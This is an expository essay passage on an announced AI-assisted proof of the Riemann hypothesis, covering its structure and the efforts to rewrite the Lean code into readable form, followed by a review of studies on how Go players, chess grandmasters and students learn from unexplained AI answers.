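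The proof works in the opposite direction, using primes to learn about the zeros. For a number *x*, it adds up log *p* × (*x*/*n* − 1) over every *n* up to *x* that is a power of a prime *p*. When *x* is 10, the values of *n* are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the total is 9.11. The smooth approximation *x* log *x* − 1.577*x* gives 7.25. *G*(*x*) is the total minus this approximation, so *G*(10) is 1.86.

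Bartosz Naskręcki's atlas of the argument, *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), plots this difference up to ten million. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, *G*(*x*) must stay within about 0.046√*x* of 1.84. At *x* = 10, the allowed range is about 1.69 to 1.98.

Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to *G*. The wave from a zero with real part 1/2 grows in height like √*x*, while the wave from a zero with real part 0.7 would grow like *x* to the power 0.7. When *x* is 10⁴⁰, these growth rates give 10²⁰ and 10²⁸. The zeros are symmetric about the line with real part 1/2, so a proof only needs to rule out zeros to the right of that line.

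The hard part of the proof shows only that *G* doesn't rise much above √*x*. More exactly, for any small positive *δ*, it gives an upper bound of *x* to the power 1/2 + *δ* over long enough ranges of large *x*. It doesn't limit how far *G* can fall. A zero off the line would still violate this bound, because it can't push *G* far down without also pushing it far up.

Suppose there is a zero with real part 0.7. Its wave averages out to nothing, and so does any mixture of such waves. For the crests to stay below the bound, *G* as a whole would have to sit lower by about the wave's height. Only a zero at a real number could shift *G* steadily in one direction. The zeta function has no such zero between 0 and 1, and if it had one, the shift would be upwards. The crests would therefore exceed the bound, so there is no zero with real part 0.7.

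The proof makes this precise with the Mellin transform, which measures how strongly each possible wave is present in a function. Mathematicians already knew this kind of argument. In Liu's text, the step from the bound to the zeros takes about seven pages.

The sum in the proof leaves out about half of the primes. Among the numbers *a* + *bi*, for example, 5 splits into two factors but 3 stays prime. Liu uses a similar number system built from √−*d*, where *d* is a prime, and essentially counts only the primes that stay prime there. This adds waves of the opposite sign from the zeros of other L-functions, and these might cancel the wave from the zero you want to rule out. Liu therefore chooses *d* after fixing the suspected zero, so that those L-functions have no zeros nearby.

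### Where the bound comes from

The bound rests on the fact that a whole number other than zero has size at least 1.

A small example shows how this can limit a sum over primes. Two arrows with whole-number coordinates, such as (30, 10) and (20, 10), span a parallelogram, here with area 30 × 10 − 10 × 20 = 100. If two such arrows don't lie along the same line, the area is a nonzero whole number, so it is at least 1. It is also at most the product of the arrows' lengths.

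Suppose that neither arrow is longer than 40 and that some whole number *N* divides all four coordinates. Dividing by *N* leaves arrows with whole-number coordinates and length at most 40/*N*. Their parallelogram has area at least 1 and at most (40/*N*)², so *N* is at most 40. If *N* is a product of primes, its logarithm is a sum over primes, so this gives an upper bound on that sum. It gives no lower bound, because *N* could be 1, which is why the proof limits *G* only from above.

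In the real proof, the arrows have an enormous number of coordinates, which come from automorphic forms, a broader class of functions that includes modular forms. Liu divides the arrows by a product of prime powers whose exponents come from the weighted sum over primes. The counterpart of the area is a determinant, which is at most the product of the arrows' lengths. The determinant also can't be too small, because of the product formula, which extends the fact that a nonzero whole number is at least 1 to larger number systems.

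With a single set of arrows, the errors in these estimates would swamp the information about primes. The new idea is to repeat a construction, called a theta lift, about √*x* times.

A theta function is a series such as 1 + 2*q* + 2*q*⁴ + 2*q*⁹ + …, in which the exponents are the squares. If you multiply this series by itself, the coefficient of *q*⁵ is 8, because there are eight ways to write 5 as a sum of two squares when you count signs and order. Other theta functions have two sets of variables. If you multiply such a function by an automorphic form in the first set and integrate over that set, you get an automorphic form in the second. This operation, called a theta lift, works much like multiplying a list of numbers by a table to get a new list. Mathematicians have used theta lifts for decades, but the proof feeds the result of each into the next.

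Liu estimates the logarithm of the determinant from above and below. Write *r* for *G*(*x*)/*x*, *m* for the number of lifts, *A* for the main term and *E* for the error. With some details left out, the estimates per dimension are

*A* − 3*E* ≤ logarithm of the determinant ≤ *A* − *mr* + *E*.

The main term cancels, so *mr* is at most 4*E*, and *r* is at most 4*E*/*m*. Each lift adds another copy of *r*, while *E* stays below a small power of *x* for every chain length the proof uses. With √*x* lifts, *r* is at most a small power of *x* divided by √*x*. Multiplying by *x* shows that *G*(*x*) is at most √*x* times a small power of *x*, which rules out the zeros.

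So the 1/2 in the Riemann hypothesis comes from the length of the chain. This is a piece of explanation that a person can remember.

The outline above also leaves out much of the proof. The coordinates aren't quite whole numbers, and Liu has to show that the leftover denominators are small and that the determinant isn't zero. The lower estimate takes more than 300 pages and uses Galois representations, which describe the symmetries of number systems with matrices, to control which primes can divide which numbers. The outline gives little idea of why this estimate works.

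### The likeness to Stepanov's method

Number theorists can learn the plan even faster, because it resembles one they know. Alpöge traces it to a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 to prove a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for curves.

For the curve that illustrated murmurations, now written *v*² = *u*³ − *u*, the counterpart of the hypothesis is that the number of solutions for a prime *p* differs from *p* by at most 2√*p*. For *p* = 5 there are seven solutions, so the difference is 2, and 2√5 is about 4.5.

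Stepanov's idea was to construct a polynomial, not identically zero, that vanishes at every solution many times over. For example, (*u* − 2)³ vanishes three times over at *u* = 2. A polynomial can't have more roots than its degree, even if you count repeats. So if there are *S* solutions and each counts *M* times, then *SM* is at most the degree. Suppose you can keep the degree down to *pM* + *Cp*, for some constant *C*. Then

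*M*(*S* − *p*) ≤ *Cp*, so *S* − *p* ≤ *Cp*/*M*.

If *M* is about √*p*, the number of solutions exceeds *p* by at most about *C*√*p*. The inequality has the same form as *mr* ≤ 4*E*. In both cases, you count the quantity you care about many times while the error grows slowly or not at all, and then divide.

People had wanted a version of this for ordinary primes but had nothing to use for *M*. You recognise a repeated root by differentiating the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. In the new proof, each theta lift takes the place of one repeat. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting that the chain should have about √*x* lifts, and singles this out as the suggestion most likely to astonish other mathematicians.

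### Maps of the code

Readers first tried to find out what was in the files. Naskręcki's atlas divides the argument into fourteen components, and by late on 20 November it already recorded which parts had passed which checks. It also reports an experiment in which the bound on *G* was replaced with an assumption, and Lean confirmed that the Riemann hypothesis follows from that assumption. People therefore knew almost at once that all the difficulty was in proving the bound.

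Formal code does this better than prose, because Lean can check whether a part stands on its own, while readers of an ordinary paper have to judge that for themselves. But the experiment only located the hard part and did not explain it.

Other maps were less informative. The treemap colours each file by its area of mathematics, but the classifier's labels match a language model's only about half the time. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Zador used Claude to help compare five formal proofs and found that the Riemann proof ranged most widely. Its steps were spread over the equivalent of 12 of 35 fields, and 29% of the links between steps joined different fields. Zador warns that the steps were sorted into fields automatically, largely by file name. If the finding is roughly right, the proof was hard to understand partly because very few people know that many fields well.

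Volunteers also tried to shorten the code. According to Jay, the final argument made up only 6.6% of it, and the rest built the tools for it, including a lot of established theory that Mathlib lacked. Removing everything the final theorem didn't use would have saved at most about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. The proof was long because of how Claude had written it and how much background it needed.

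### From code to a written proof

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote the first long guide to the proof, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. He wrote it with Claude, Codex and Gemini, which presumably explains how it grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 a day later. It treats only the zeta function, in the style of classical number theory, and works through the simplest case in full.

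The guide reduces the bound on the primes to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright, so it is not a proof of the bound. Readers can still learn a good deal from the hypotheses, which describe in classical terms what the machinery has to establish. Rubinstein also lists what remains to be written up.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released a much shorter Lean proof that he had written with colleagues and Claude. The more compact of its two editions has about 76,000 lines of code, or 113,000 lines with comments and blanks, about 150 times fewer than the original. Even the 6.6% of the original that contained the final argument was more than a million lines, so Sernau's group must have found shorter mathematics as well as tidier code. Rubinstein confirmed the next day that the compact edition proves exactly the same five theorems.

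The other edition has about 300,000 lines of code and is probably more important for understanding. Jay reports that it has a clearer structure, plenty of documentation and a guide for readers. Only one of the 175,187 files in the original contained a comment. It is sensible to make a proof four times longer than necessary so that people can follow it, which is why line count is a poor measure of how well anyone understands a proof.

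Liu then turned the readable edition into the 700-page text. It relies on the published literature and never refers to the Lean code, so a specialist can check it as they would any other paper. Codex and Claude helped with drafting, reasoning and checking references. Liu thanks Kaiwen Jin for pointing out an error, so at least one other person had read some of it closely.

The text opens with a three-page summary of its six parts, and the inequality with *A*, *m* and *E* comes from that summary. Unlike many AI-written proofs, the text lets readers see what each part is for before they read any of them.

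On 1 December Jack Thorne gave his crowded lecture in Cambridge, which Plus Maths covered three days later. Thorne works on automorphic forms and Galois representations, so he was well placed to explain the hardest parts of the proof. The large audience shows that many people wanted an explanation, but attendance can't show how many got one.

*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), which appeared the day after the lecture, builds on the work of Alpöge, Sernau and Rubinstein and simplifies the route from the primes to the zeros. It needs only an average of the sum over primes at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. Roughly, this might be enough because the fourth powers eventually become dense enough to sample any given wave in *G*. The slowest wave, which comes from the lowest zero, repeats whenever *x* grows by about 56%. From 100⁴ to 101⁴, *x* grows by only 4%, so the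 fourth powers sample each cycle of this wave many times. Faster waves need larger fourth powers.

Holtz also restates the remaining estimate in a form that doesn't depend on a choice of coordinates. However, the paper doesn't derive the arithmetic bound for the part of that estimate that concerns divisibility by primes, where most of the difficulty lies. Holtz has simplified the easier part of the proof, and people still need Liu's hundreds of pages for the rest. It is unclear from the abstract whether AI helped.

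### What people can do with the proof

Extending a proof to new cases is good evidence of understanding, and this happened within nine days. On 29 November Liu and the company Axiom each released a proof of the hypothesis for the zeta functions of two large classes of number systems. Both use determinants and theta lifts, but they reach the new cases by different routes. That two groups adapted the same strategy in different ways suggests that the proof had become a method, not just a file that passes a check. The evidence is weaker because it is unclear how much of the adaptation people did themselves, since Axiom's business is mathematical AI and Liu used AI systems on the written proof.

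Another test is to say why the proof doesn't work for Davenport and Heilbronn's function, which has zeros off the line. The outline is enough to answer this. Their function is a mixture of two L-functions, and the proof shows that the zeros of each one are on the line. But the mixture isn't a product over primes, so it has no suitable sum over primes to bound. This answer is less impressive than it sounds, because number theorists had long expected any proof to use the product over primes somewhere and could have given much the same answer in October.

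A more revealing question is what goes wrong if the chain is longer. If a chain of *x*<sup>0.6</sup> lifts worked as well as one of √*x*, *G*(*x*) would stay below roughly *x*<sup>0.4</sup>. That is impossible, because the zeros on the line already make *G* swing by about √*x*. So some error has to grow once the chain gets too long. Anyone can see this from the outline, but identifying the error and explaining why it starts to grow at √*x* takes a much better understanding of the proof.

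### Where the explanation came from

De Toffoli and Duede called the proof an "empty triumph", which fairly described what readers could learn from the code on 20 November but was much less fair by December. The code was a good starting point for an explanation. Sernau's group could rewrite it freely, knowing that Lean would catch any mistake, and Liu had a documented and certified version to work from. But people seem to have learned very little by reading the original files, and they learned nearly everything they got from the code after an AI system had helped to rewrite it.

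The idea that makes sense of the code came from Alpöge's four pages. He said that the argument descended from Stepanov's, that theta lifts replaced repeated roots, and that the chain had about √*x* of these lifts. Some of the people mapping the code used his timeline to work out what they were looking at. An AI system might have found the same summary in the code, but nobody had to try, so this case can't show how well people would understand a proof whose author didn't explain it. Alpöge also couldn't answer every question about the proof, because Claude had supplied much of the part he knew least about.

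The most unusual thing about the case was the attention it received. Dozens of people compiled the code within a day, a company assigned researchers to simplify it, and several mathematicians put aside other work to write about it. Most of OpenAI's 372 October results received no comparable attention, although many were only a few dozen pages long.

It is hard to say how much the attention mattered, because AI did so much of the work. If rewriting an unreadable proof mostly takes computing time, a company could do the same for hundreds of lesser theorems. But the people who contributed would be harder to replace. Rubinstein chose to recast the argument in classical terms, Liu knew the literature well enough to do without the Lean code, and Jin found an error. If a company produced a 700-page text for a lesser theorem, there might be nobody who cared enough to read it.

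## Experiments: what people learn from unexplained answers

Nobody tested readers of the Riemann proof before and after they read it, so most of the evidence about what they learned comes from what they have written since. Researchers have run better-controlled studies in simpler settings. Some examined how mathematicians judge explanations, and others measured whether people improved after seeing answers without reasons. Professional Go players improved, but people who practised mathematics with AI often did worse once they had to work alone.

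### Do mathematicians agree about what explains?

Philosophers disagree about whether even a three-line proof by induction is explanatory, which might mean that calling a proof "explanatory" only expresses a preference. In *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) asked mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read and rate how well each of 80 adjectives described it. The ratings varied along four main dimensions (aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision), and beauty had little relation to simplicity.

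*Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, by Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, reports that 255 mathematicians tended to apply "explanatory", one of 80 adjectives in the study, to proofs they also found useful, precise and not very intricate. In a later study, 112 mathematicians didn't agree much when they rated a single proof using 20 adjectives, but that list didn't include "explanatory".

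Mejía Ramos and colleagues gave mathematicians an easier task, showing them two proofs at a time and asking which one better explained why the theorem holds. People are better at comparing two things than at judging each alone, just as they are better at saying which of two rooms is hotter than at guessing the temperature of either. The 38 participants, from the University of Auckland and Rutgers University, made 20 comparisons each.

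All nine proofs proved the same small theorem, that if *x*³ − 6*x*² + 11*x* − 6 = 2*x* − 2, then *x* is 1 or 4. You can prove it by moving everything to the left, which gives *x*³ − 6*x*² + 9*x* − 4 = 0, and factorising this as (*x* − 1)²(*x* − 4) = 0. The researchers used the 760 answers to score each proof. If one proof scores *d* more than another, a mathematician is expected to prefer it with probability *eᵈ*/(1 + *eᵈ*), which is 73% when *d* is 1 and 95% when *d* is 3.

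| Proof | Score |
|---|---|
| Factorises the equation in a few lines of prose | 1.52 |
| States the factorisation in one line | 1.23 |
| Substitutes *x* = *y* + 1 | 1.01 |
| Shows that a third solution would imply 1 = 0 | 0.78 |
| Shows that the two sides differ if *x* is neither 1 nor 4 | 0.56 |
| Factorises as in the first proof, but in two columns with more detail | −0.18 |
| Uses a Taylor series | −0.25 |
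| Deforms a picture of a cube into a box with sides *x* − 1, *x* − 1 and *x* − 4 | −1.97 |
| Finds solutions very close to 1 and 4 by computer | −2.70 |

The mathematicians agreed closely. When the researchers repeatedly split them into two random groups and scored the proofs separately for each, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of about 0.95, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Pure and applied mathematicians also agreed.

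Their judgments don't fit the philosophers' theories nearly as well. The first proof and the two-column proof contain the same argument, so on Steiner's, Kitcher's or Lange's theory they should score about the same. But the scores imply that a mathematician would prefer the first about 85% of the time, even though the researchers told participants to ignore how an audience might receive the proofs. The researchers suspect that the extra detail in the two-column proof hindered expert readers. This fits the theory that explanations are whatever produces understanding, though two of the researchers, Inglis and Mejía Ramos, also proposed that theory.

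On Lange's theory, it makes little sense to ask why this theorem holds, because nothing about the equation is striking. Yet the mathematicians gave consistent answers, which is another problem for his theory. Lange could reply that they were really ranking the proofs by clarity. The study can't rule this out, because the researchers never asked whether any of the nine proofs explained the theorem at all.

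Philosophers also often use pictures as examples of proofs that explain, and many have thought that proofs by contradiction generally don't. In this study, the proof by contradiction would be judged more explanatory than the picture about 94% of the time. One example of each is weak evidence about pictures and proofs by contradiction in general, and this picture might just be a bad one.

Mejía Ramos and colleagues expect less agreement about harder or more specialised proofs, because readers' background knowledge would vary more. The method could still be useful for AI proofs, for example by having a panel of mathematicians compare OpenAI's October papers with the volunteers' rewrites. That would show which version readers think explains more, though they might still be unable to do anything new after reading it.

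### Go players after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, with some moves that no expert would have expected. AlphaGo's published games showed professionals what a stronger player would do, but not why.

Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, studied 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between 2014 and 2020. They used the program Leela Zero to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The average loss was 3.5 percentage points.

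In the year and a half after AlphaGo's victory, professionals studied its games and discussed what it might have been aiming for, but their moves improved very little. In October 2017, Leela Zero became freely available to anyone with a good enough computer to run it. The average loss over each player's first 50 moves soon clearly fell, but later moves didn't improve.

South Korean men have to serve in the military for 18 to 24 months, and players who were serving had little access to the new programs. Their moves didn't improve over the same period, which makes it more likely that the programs caused the other players' improvement. But soldiers also had less time to study and could play in at most one tournament a month.

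Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from Leela Zero's "reasoning processes" and not from its moves alone. The program showed the moves it had evaluated, the estimated chance of winning after each, and the predicted continuation of play. These weren't reasons in the usual sense, because they didn't include an explanation of why a move was good.

Players could also ask it about any position. Someone who preferred a different move could enter it, watch the estimate drop and see how a strong opponent would respond. So they may have learned mainly from testing their own ideas. The study can't separate this from the effect of seeing the program's calculations, since both became possible at the same time. Players may also have needed more than a year to absorb what AlphaGo had shown them.

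### Memorising or learning?

Players might have improved just by memorising the program's moves. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, using 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They judged only the first 60 moves of each game, using another program, KataGo. The quality of play stayed fairly flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

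About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice. The quality of the other 60% also rose, and those moves can't have come from memorising that choice. Quality rose for moves 21 to 50 as well, although by move 21 about 99% of games had already diverged from every earlier game in the data. Players also responded better just after an opponent made a move that the program wouldn't have chosen, when memorised sequences would have been little help.

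This is good evidence that professionals learned something they could apply to unfamiliar positions, which is roughly what a test of understanding should measure. It doesn't show what they learned. They may have worked out new principles, or developed a better sense of which positions are good without being able to put it into words.

They also became better at playing new moves. In each game, Shin and colleagues identified the first move that made the sequence of play different from any earlier game. Before 2016 these new moves were about 0.6 percentage points worse than other moves, after allowing for who played them and when in the game they came. Afterwards the difference was less than 0.1 points. New moves also came earlier in the game. It is still unclear whether trying new moves made people play better, or whether better players could try them with less risk.

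Professional Go players abandoned many of their traditional openings and mostly settled on the same few replacements. In this respect, play became less varied. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 70,000 professional games and recorded the first eight moves in the corner where play began. Before 2017, the four most popular patterns made up about 8–13% of the total each year, but the top four's share later rose as high as 37%. The most popular pattern of the AI era had almost never appeared before, but soon accounted for 18.7%.

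The strongest players changed the most. In 2021 ten patterns accounted for 66.8% of the openings played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because AI doesn't explain its moves, so only very skilled players can work out why the moves are good and how to continue. That seems plausible, but the strongest players might also have copied the programs more diligently. The study measured which openings people played, and copying would produce the same figures.

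Age seems to matter as well as skill. *Computers and chess masters* describes earlier work by Choi and colleagues in which younger Go players improved considerably more than older ones.

A modern Go program is also quite close to the kind of oracle that Rav thought would doom mathematics. No human has had a rating above 3,900, while one version of AlphaGo reached 5,185, so a person would lose practically every game against it. Yet Go survived, and *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* describes the programs as a boon to the game, partly because they gave people better ways to study. However, an AI system that proves a theorem takes away every mathematician's chance to prove it first, whereas Go programs didn't take away anyone's chance of winning a tournament, because tournaments are contests between people.

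### Teaching grandmasters without words

The Go studies examined what players had already done. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead tried to teach people concepts that only a machine had learned. The machine was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

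When AlphaZero evaluates a position, its neural network produces thousands of numbers. The researchers compared the line of play it preferred with lines it considered and rejected, and looked for a simple combination of these numbers that was consistently higher along the preferred line. They treated each such combination as a possible concept. To test whether a concept was useful, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checked whether that version made better choices in new positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also discarded concepts that seemed to appear as much in human games as in AlphaZero's.

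In one of the resulting positions, most players would capture a pawn with a rook and press their attack on the black king. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to the first row to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This plan took longer and relieved the pressure on the king, but it was the only one that kept White's advantage.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve puzzles based on several of these concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred play for the same puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

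| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

Four people is a very small sample, and there was no comparison group. The grandmasters may simply have realised that the answers would be strange and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with such experienced players. A group that saw AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions would have helped to test it. The researchers made a similar comparison when they trained the weaker program, which learned less from random positions than from ones chosen to illustrate a concept.

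If the result holds up, strong players can learn a concept from about four worked examples, even when nobody can say what the concept is. The researchers themselves had trouble putting the concepts into words. They tentatively describe one as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, a description that fits much of chess. If understanding consists of abilities, the grandmasters understood a little more than before, but they would have struggled to pass on what they had learned except by showing someone else the same puzzles.

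But they could often give reasons for a particular move. One explained that a quiet queen move stopped an enemy knight, protected a pawn and prepared another pawn's advance. Seeing how play would continue probably made these reasons much easier to find. Mathematicians could look for reasons in the same way if a machine gave them several related constructions, as Tao did with AlphaEvolve's Nikodym sets. But a single certified theorem gives them far less to compare.

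### Answers with and without explanations

The most direct comparison between explained and unexplained answers comes from school mathematics. In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had adults practise high-school problems and then answer similar questions without help. Those who saw explanations written by a language model learned more than those who saw only the correct answers. The benefit was largest for people who tried the problem before reading the explanation.

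In a second experiment, some of the explanations contained arithmetic errors and ended with the wrong answer. Surprisingly, people who read these still learned more than people who saw only the right answer, though less than people who read a correct explanation. This may be because readers can learn the method despite the errors. Suppose the problem is to find the average speed of a car that travels 150 km in 2.5 hours. You can learn to divide the distance by the time from an explanation even if the result is miscalculated as 50 km/h. The correct answer alone, 60 km/h, doesn't show you how to solve the next problem.

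So people can learn more from a flawed argument than from a correct answer, as Heawood did when he found most of a proof of the five colour theorem in Kempe's failed proof of the four colour theorem. But the experiment is a very limited model of learning. EdTech Evolved's *Research Roundup* notes that the first experiment had 1,202 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and that each saw just two practice problems and two test problems.

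It probably doesn't matter much whether a person or a machine writes explanations at this level. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to receive help from ChatGPT, help from human tutors or no help. Only ChatGPT's help led to significantly more learning than no help, but its advantage over the tutors' help wasn't significant. A study of this size could easily miss a modest difference in either direction.

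### Practising with an AI that gives the answer

Explanations are useful only if people read them. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a large high school in Turkey. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the experiment ran in autumn 2023 over four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the mathematics curriculum.

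KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports an experiment in which some students practised with a chatbot much like the ordinary ChatGPT. They solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later exam that everyone took unaided. A third group used a version that gave hints but not answers. They solved 127% more practice problems correctly than the students without AI, but did no better than them on the exam.

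The hints therefore prevented the harm but produced no measurable gain. The practice scores were a very poor guide to learning, since the group with the unrestricted chatbot did much better than the control group in practice and then did worse afterwards. Students could choose whether to ask the unrestricted chatbot for explanations, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of unexplained answers. Many of them seem to have relied on the chatbot too heavily.

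Liu, Christian and colleagues found a similar effect in adults after about ten minutes, in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). They recruited 354 people online to solve 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. For the first 12, about half had an AI assistant that already had the solutions. The assistant then disappeared without warning. On the last three problems, people who had had the assistant got 57% right, compared with 74% for the others.

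Much of that gap may have come from a design flaw that the researchers point out. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could avoid this by asking the assistant. The control group lost 43 people and the AI group lost six. In a second experiment, with 667 people, the researchers based exclusions on a short test taken before anyone had AI. The gap was much smaller, 71% against 77%, but still real. People who had used AI also skipped more of the final problems, though in the second experiment this could have been chance.

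The researchers also asked participants in the second experiment how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mostly asked for answers got 65% of the final problems right, and those who asked for hints or clarifications got 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants who said they hadn't used the assistant got 89%, far more than the control group, although neither group had any help from AI. The people who chose not to use it were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, so differences between the other groups may partly reflect who was in them as well as how they used the assistant.

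People in both groups saw the correct solution on the screen whenever they got a problem wrong. Unlike the other group, the control group attempted or skipped every problem before seeing a solution. Kumar and colleagues also found that people learned most when they tried first.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) is an observational study of millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. It compared problems that are easy to hand over to a chatbot with ones that aren't, and supervised students with unsupervised ones. It concludes that AI reduced the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. The students weren't randomly assigned to use AI, but the results are consistent with those of the trials and cover years instead of minutes.

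University students are a little closer to mathematicians. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* combined the results of many studies and found no reliable sign that the effects of AI depended on the discipline, the length of the study or the version of the model. This gives no reason to think mathematics is a special case, though most university coursework is very different from reading a research paper.

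### From games and exercises to research

The Go professionals improved and the Turkish students didn't, even though both groups could get answers from an AI. One likely reason is that the professionals already knew a great deal, so they could often see what a move was for. Another is that they had to play tournaments without the program, and a move they didn't understand was of little use once the opponent did something unexpected. Students who wanted to finish their exercises could use the answers immediately without understanding them.

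Research mathematicians have the professionals' expertise, but they can use AI while they work, which makes them more like the students. Many mathematicians are much keener than a typical teenager to know why things are true, which may or may not be enough to make up for having AI available.

Feedback is also much faster in Go than in mathematics. A program can estimate within seconds how good any move is, and a player can try hundreds of alternatives in an afternoon. Lean can check a completed step about as quickly, but it doesn't estimate whether a valid step brings you closer to a proof. You may need months to find out whether you understand an idea well enough to prove something new with it.

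The answers in these studies were also short. A chess move or the solution to a fraction problem takes a moment to read, and participants could see several similar examples. None of the studies gave people anything like a proof of several hundred pages, where just following the argument is a large part of the work. The studies are therefore better evidence about short results, such as the Jacobian counterexample, than about the Riemann proof.

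And better performance isn't always better understanding. A Go player can improve by developing a vague sense that one shape is better than another. That helps in Go, but a mathematician who only senses that a lemma is true still has to prove it, or have a machine prove it. On the fraction problems, people who had just lost their assistant might have understood fractions as well as ever but done worse because they were less willing to make an effort, particularly as their pay didn't depend on getting the answers right.

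No published trial seems to have tested what research mathematicians learn from AI proofs, but one wouldn't be hard to design. For a few of OpenAI's October papers, researchers could randomly give graduate students in the right field either the theorem with a certificate that it is correct, the original paper, or a volunteer's rewritten version. A week later, without AI, the students would say which of several altered versions of the theorem the paper's method could prove, and where it would fail for the others. The results from students who had only the certificate would show how much a good mathematician can work out from knowing only that the theorem is true.
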